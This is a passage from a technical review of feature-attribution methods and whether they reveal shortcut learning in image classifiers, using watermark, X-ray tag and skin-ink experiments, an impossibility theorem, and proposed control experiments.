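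In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) added hospital tags, bright lines or a slanted obstruction to training X-rays that showed an enlarged heart, varying the share altered from 0% to 100%. They then measured what share of the artefact's pixels ranked in the top 10% of the attribution map. This score should rise as more training images contain the artefact. Of the five methods they applied to a standard network, SHAP came closest to that pattern. It worked very well for tags but had trouble with bright lines. Guided Backpropagation gave similar scores whether or not the training images had contained the artefact.

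Sun and colleagues evaluated only images in which the artefact changed the prediction, but expected a score of zero for networks trained without the artefact. That target is too strict, because if adding the artefact changes a network's prediction, the network depends on it in that image. A faithful map should show that dependence even if the artefact was absent from training.

SHAP was the best of the standard methods in both studies. The version that Sun and colleagues used hides parts of the picture and records the output, which makes it partly an editing test. Gradient SHAP relies on gradients instead. Clark and colleagues tested no method that hides regions, so their results may not apply to such methods.

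### Why some region scores respond to training

The results for cats and dogs seem to conflict with those for horses and zebras, where the watermark rose in Hinns and Martens' rankings as it became more common in the zebra training images. The ink study is a weaker counterexample. Pfau and colleagues found that ink scores varied less between diagnoses after rebalancing, but the change was not significant, and it was in the spread of the scores, not their overall level.

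The two watermark experiments differed in several ways.

| | Cats and dogs | Horses and zebras |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution method | Five methods, including two kinds of LRP | The basic form of LRP |
| Absolute values | For each pixel, before averaging | For each region, after averaging |
| Region score | Ratio to the image average | Rank among 12 named regions |
| Position | Fixed in one experiment, random in another | A random corner |
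| Watermarks in training | Tied, unrelated or absent | On a varying share of zebras and no horses |

The attribution method is an unlikely explanation, because the basic form of LRP is almost the same as the version with a small constant. The watermark's position is also an unlikely explanation, because moving the watermark made little difference for cats and dogs.

The treatment of signs is a better candidate. A network that has learned to associate a watermark with zebras may give most of the watermark's pixels positive scores, while in a network that has never encountered the watermark, its edges may raise the output in some places and lower it in others. Here are invented scores for two such networks.

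| Network | Half of the watermark's pixels | The other half | Absolute value after averaging | Absolute value before averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the watermark | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Never encountered it | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The network that learned the watermark scores higher when averaging comes before taking absolute values, as in the zebra experiment. The other network scores higher when the order is reversed, as in the experiment with cats and dogs, so the same networks could produce both results.

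Using ranks might also matter. If a watermark's attribution is only slightly above that of the eyes and mane, a small change can move it several places in the ranking, while its ratio to the image average hardly changes. But ranks would reverse the order of two networks only if the networks also treated the other regions differently. Ranks have another weakness when features are correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful to the model, be stable and have a third desirable property.

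The strength of the cue may also explain part of the conflict. No horse had a watermark, so a watermark always meant a zebra, even when few zebras had one. Among the cats and dogs, a fifth of the watermarked photographs showed the wrong animal. The zebra networks may therefore have learned a stronger response to the watermark. However, most methods failed to reveal the strong shortcut in the lightness experiment.

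Hinns and Martens did not train a network on data in which equal shares of horses and zebras had watermarks, so their results cannot show whether the watermark's rank rose because it predicted the label or because more of the training images had watermarks. In the experiment with cats and dogs, training on uninformative watermarks lowered the ratio, which suggests that exposure alone would not explain the rise.

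Neither study tested these explanations. The code for the cat and dog experiments is public, so anyone could recalculate the scores with the signs intact. Testing the strength of the cue would require training new networks, for example on images with watermarks on 80% of the dogs and none of the cats.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A mathematical result limits what we can infer from attribution scores, whichever of these explanations is right. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers methods that are both complete and linear. Linear here means that when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

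They considered someone who uses an attribution score to decide whether a network's output responds to changes of a limited size in a feature, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray. Sensitivity is the chance of answering "yes" when the output does respond, and specificity is the chance of answering "no" when it doesn't, each for the least favourable network. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

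Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule based on the attribution score can guarantee a better result than guessing.

For example, suppose two networks each receive an image with a watermark of brightness 0.8, and the baseline is 0. The first network's output rises from 0 to 0.5 as brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. The second's stays at 0 until brightness reaches 0.7, then rises to 0.5 at 0.8. Completeness gives the watermark a score of 0.5 in both networks, because that is the difference between the output and its baseline value. But darkening the watermark from 0.8 to 0.7 leaves the first network's output unchanged and lowers the second's from 0.5 to 0.

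The proof generalises this example. It constructs a network with any combination of behaviour near the actual image and attribution score by adjusting how the network behaves further from the image. Ordinary ReLU networks can represent the necessary bends. The researchers also proved that the plain gradient, which ignores the baseline, can be used to answer the question reliably if the changes are small enough.

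The theorem covers every possible network, and training might rarely produce the troublesome ones. Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks and found that integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME also performed close to guessing on images. But each pixel was a separate feature in the image tests, and changing one pixel usually has little effect, so the results are weaker evidence about a score for all the pixels of an ink marking.

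The theorem also doesn't cover changes that reach all the way to the baseline. Removing the watermark lowers the output by 0.5 in both example networks, which matches the attribution score. With an inpainted baseline, the ink's score likewise reflects the effect of removing the ink. With an entirely black baseline, it also depends on how the network responds when the skin and the lesion darken, which is irrelevant to how much the network relies on ink.

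Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the network on inputs altered to answer it. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) instead revises the attribution method itself, dropping completeness as too restrictive and keeping only linearity. It starts with very simple functions whose explanation is obvious and combines these explanations to explain more complex models.

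### Controls for an ink study

A reference model, trained so that ink carries no information about the diagnosis, can correct for attribution that ink would attract anyway. Its training images can either contain ink equally often in every class or contain no ink at all, but these two options can lead to opposite conclusions. In the experiment with cats and dogs, the networks that had learned the shortcut scored higher than those trained with unrelated watermarks and lower than those trained without watermarks, for all five methods. An ink study should therefore train its reference model on photographs in which ink is present but equally common in every diagnosis. Because the expected difference is small, the study also needs several training runs of each network.

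An edge filter is an easier control to run because it needs no training. Researchers can calculate the ink score from the filter's map the same way as from the attribution map. If the ratio to the image average is 1.7 for the filter and 1.8 for the network, edges alone could account for almost all of the score. But a higher ratio does not prove that the network learned ink as a cue. Networks never trained on watermarked images reached 2.2 to 3.0 with both kinds of LRP, well above the filter.

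The third control is an editing test on both the examined network and the reference model. Suppose erasing the ink lowers the melanoma score by 0.20 in the examined network. If it lowers the score by 0.02 in the reference model, the likely cause is the association between ink and melanoma in the training data. If it lowers the reference model's score by 0.18, most of the effect probably comes from something else, such as ink's resemblance to pigment. An attribution score that is high in both cases cannot distinguish them.

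Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method before relying on it. For ink, researchers could assign random diagnoses to photographs of lesions and draw ink only on those labelled melanoma, so that a network would have to use the ink to be accurate. A second network could learn the real diagnoses from photographs with ink added at random. An editing test would confirm that the two networks differ in how much they depend on ink. If the region score is not clearly higher for the first network, it is unlikely to detect the weaker reliance of a real classifier.
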